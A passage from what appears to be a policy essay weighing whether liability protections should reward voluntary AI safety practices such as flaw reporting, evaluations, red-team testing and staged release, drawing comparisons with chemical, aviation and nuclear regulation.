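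AI has nothing like the emissions data that King and Lenox used. Chemical plants had to report the same substances every year whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, so researchers could compare members with nonmembers. The program looked good from inside the industry, and researchers could see its weakness only because reporting was compulsory. AI developers run different tests, and no law makes nonmembers of a voluntary scheme report comparable results, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

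AI models also change quickly. NASA could look for patterns in thousands of reports about airports and procedures that stayed much the same, but a report about a model may be out of date within months. Regulators in aviation and chemicals had also seen many ordinary accidents before they wrote their rules. The catastrophes that frontier AI laws address have not happened, so neither companies nor governments have similar experience to draw on. Both differences support keeping methods flexible, but they also make it riskier to remove liability in exchange for a fixed list of precautions.

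Having few frontier developers is an advantage. King and Lenox note that the nuclear program also involved few companies, which makes it easier to monitor them all. But regulation had reduced competition among nuclear operators, while AI developers compete hard and release new models every few months. A voluntary AI program without a strong regulator behind it would therefore lack much of what helped the nuclear program.

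### What each practice needs

The case for protection differs between the four practices. The table shows which protections the arguments and evidence support.

| Practice | Leave it voluntary? | Protect the findings? | Exempt those who adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reporting | Yes for outside researchers, but developers should have to accept reports | Yes, for reporters acting in good faith | Only reporters, and only for reasonable testing |
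| Self-chosen evaluations | No for severe hazards, though developers can choose the methods | A worrying score should not by itself prove fault | No |
| Red-team testing | No for the most capable models | Yes, if the developer promptly repairs the flaw | No |
| Staged release | Yes for routine releases, but not for models with severe risks | As for red-team testing | No |

The case for protection is strongest for people who report flaws. An outside researcher gains little from finding that an assistant invents summaries of web pages, and may lose an account or face a lawsuit. If the law protected reasonable testing, the public would learn more and give up very little. The protection should have limits, as it does in aviation. It should not cover someone who steals customers' data or uses a jailbreak to commit a crime. A developer should also remain responsible for a flaw that someone else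 reported, because once it has the report, it knows about the danger and can act on it.

Evaluations need a different kind of protection because they often measure what a model can do. A high score in biology does not mean the developer did anything wrong, and a court that treated it as an admission of fault would encourage weaker tests. But customers and regulators need to know the score, so keeping it secret would defeat the purpose of the test. Lawmakers could require developers to test for severe hazards and report every result, but let developers choose the method. Exempting a company from regulation for running the tests would reward it even if it ignored the results.

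Whether the law should shield a red-team report depends largely on what the company does after it finds a flaw. If Marlow had repaired its model before launch, there would be a good case for keeping the report out of a later lawsuit over a different failure. Marlow would have done what the law is meant to encourage, and the report would mainly show that it had looked for flaws. But Marlow launched with a filter it knew would miss some attacks, so keeping the report from the people injured at the water plant would protect its decision to ignore the finding.

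Staged release has the weakest case for an exemption, because widening access exposes the public to the model. A developer that starts with fifty careful customers still decides when to admit millions of others, and it should remain responsible for that decision. If a few good weeks with a friendly group excused it from liability, it would have a reason to choose easy pilot users and move on quickly. Companies can still sensibly choose how many customers to admit and how long each stage should last, and a legal timetable for ordinary updates would probably waste time.
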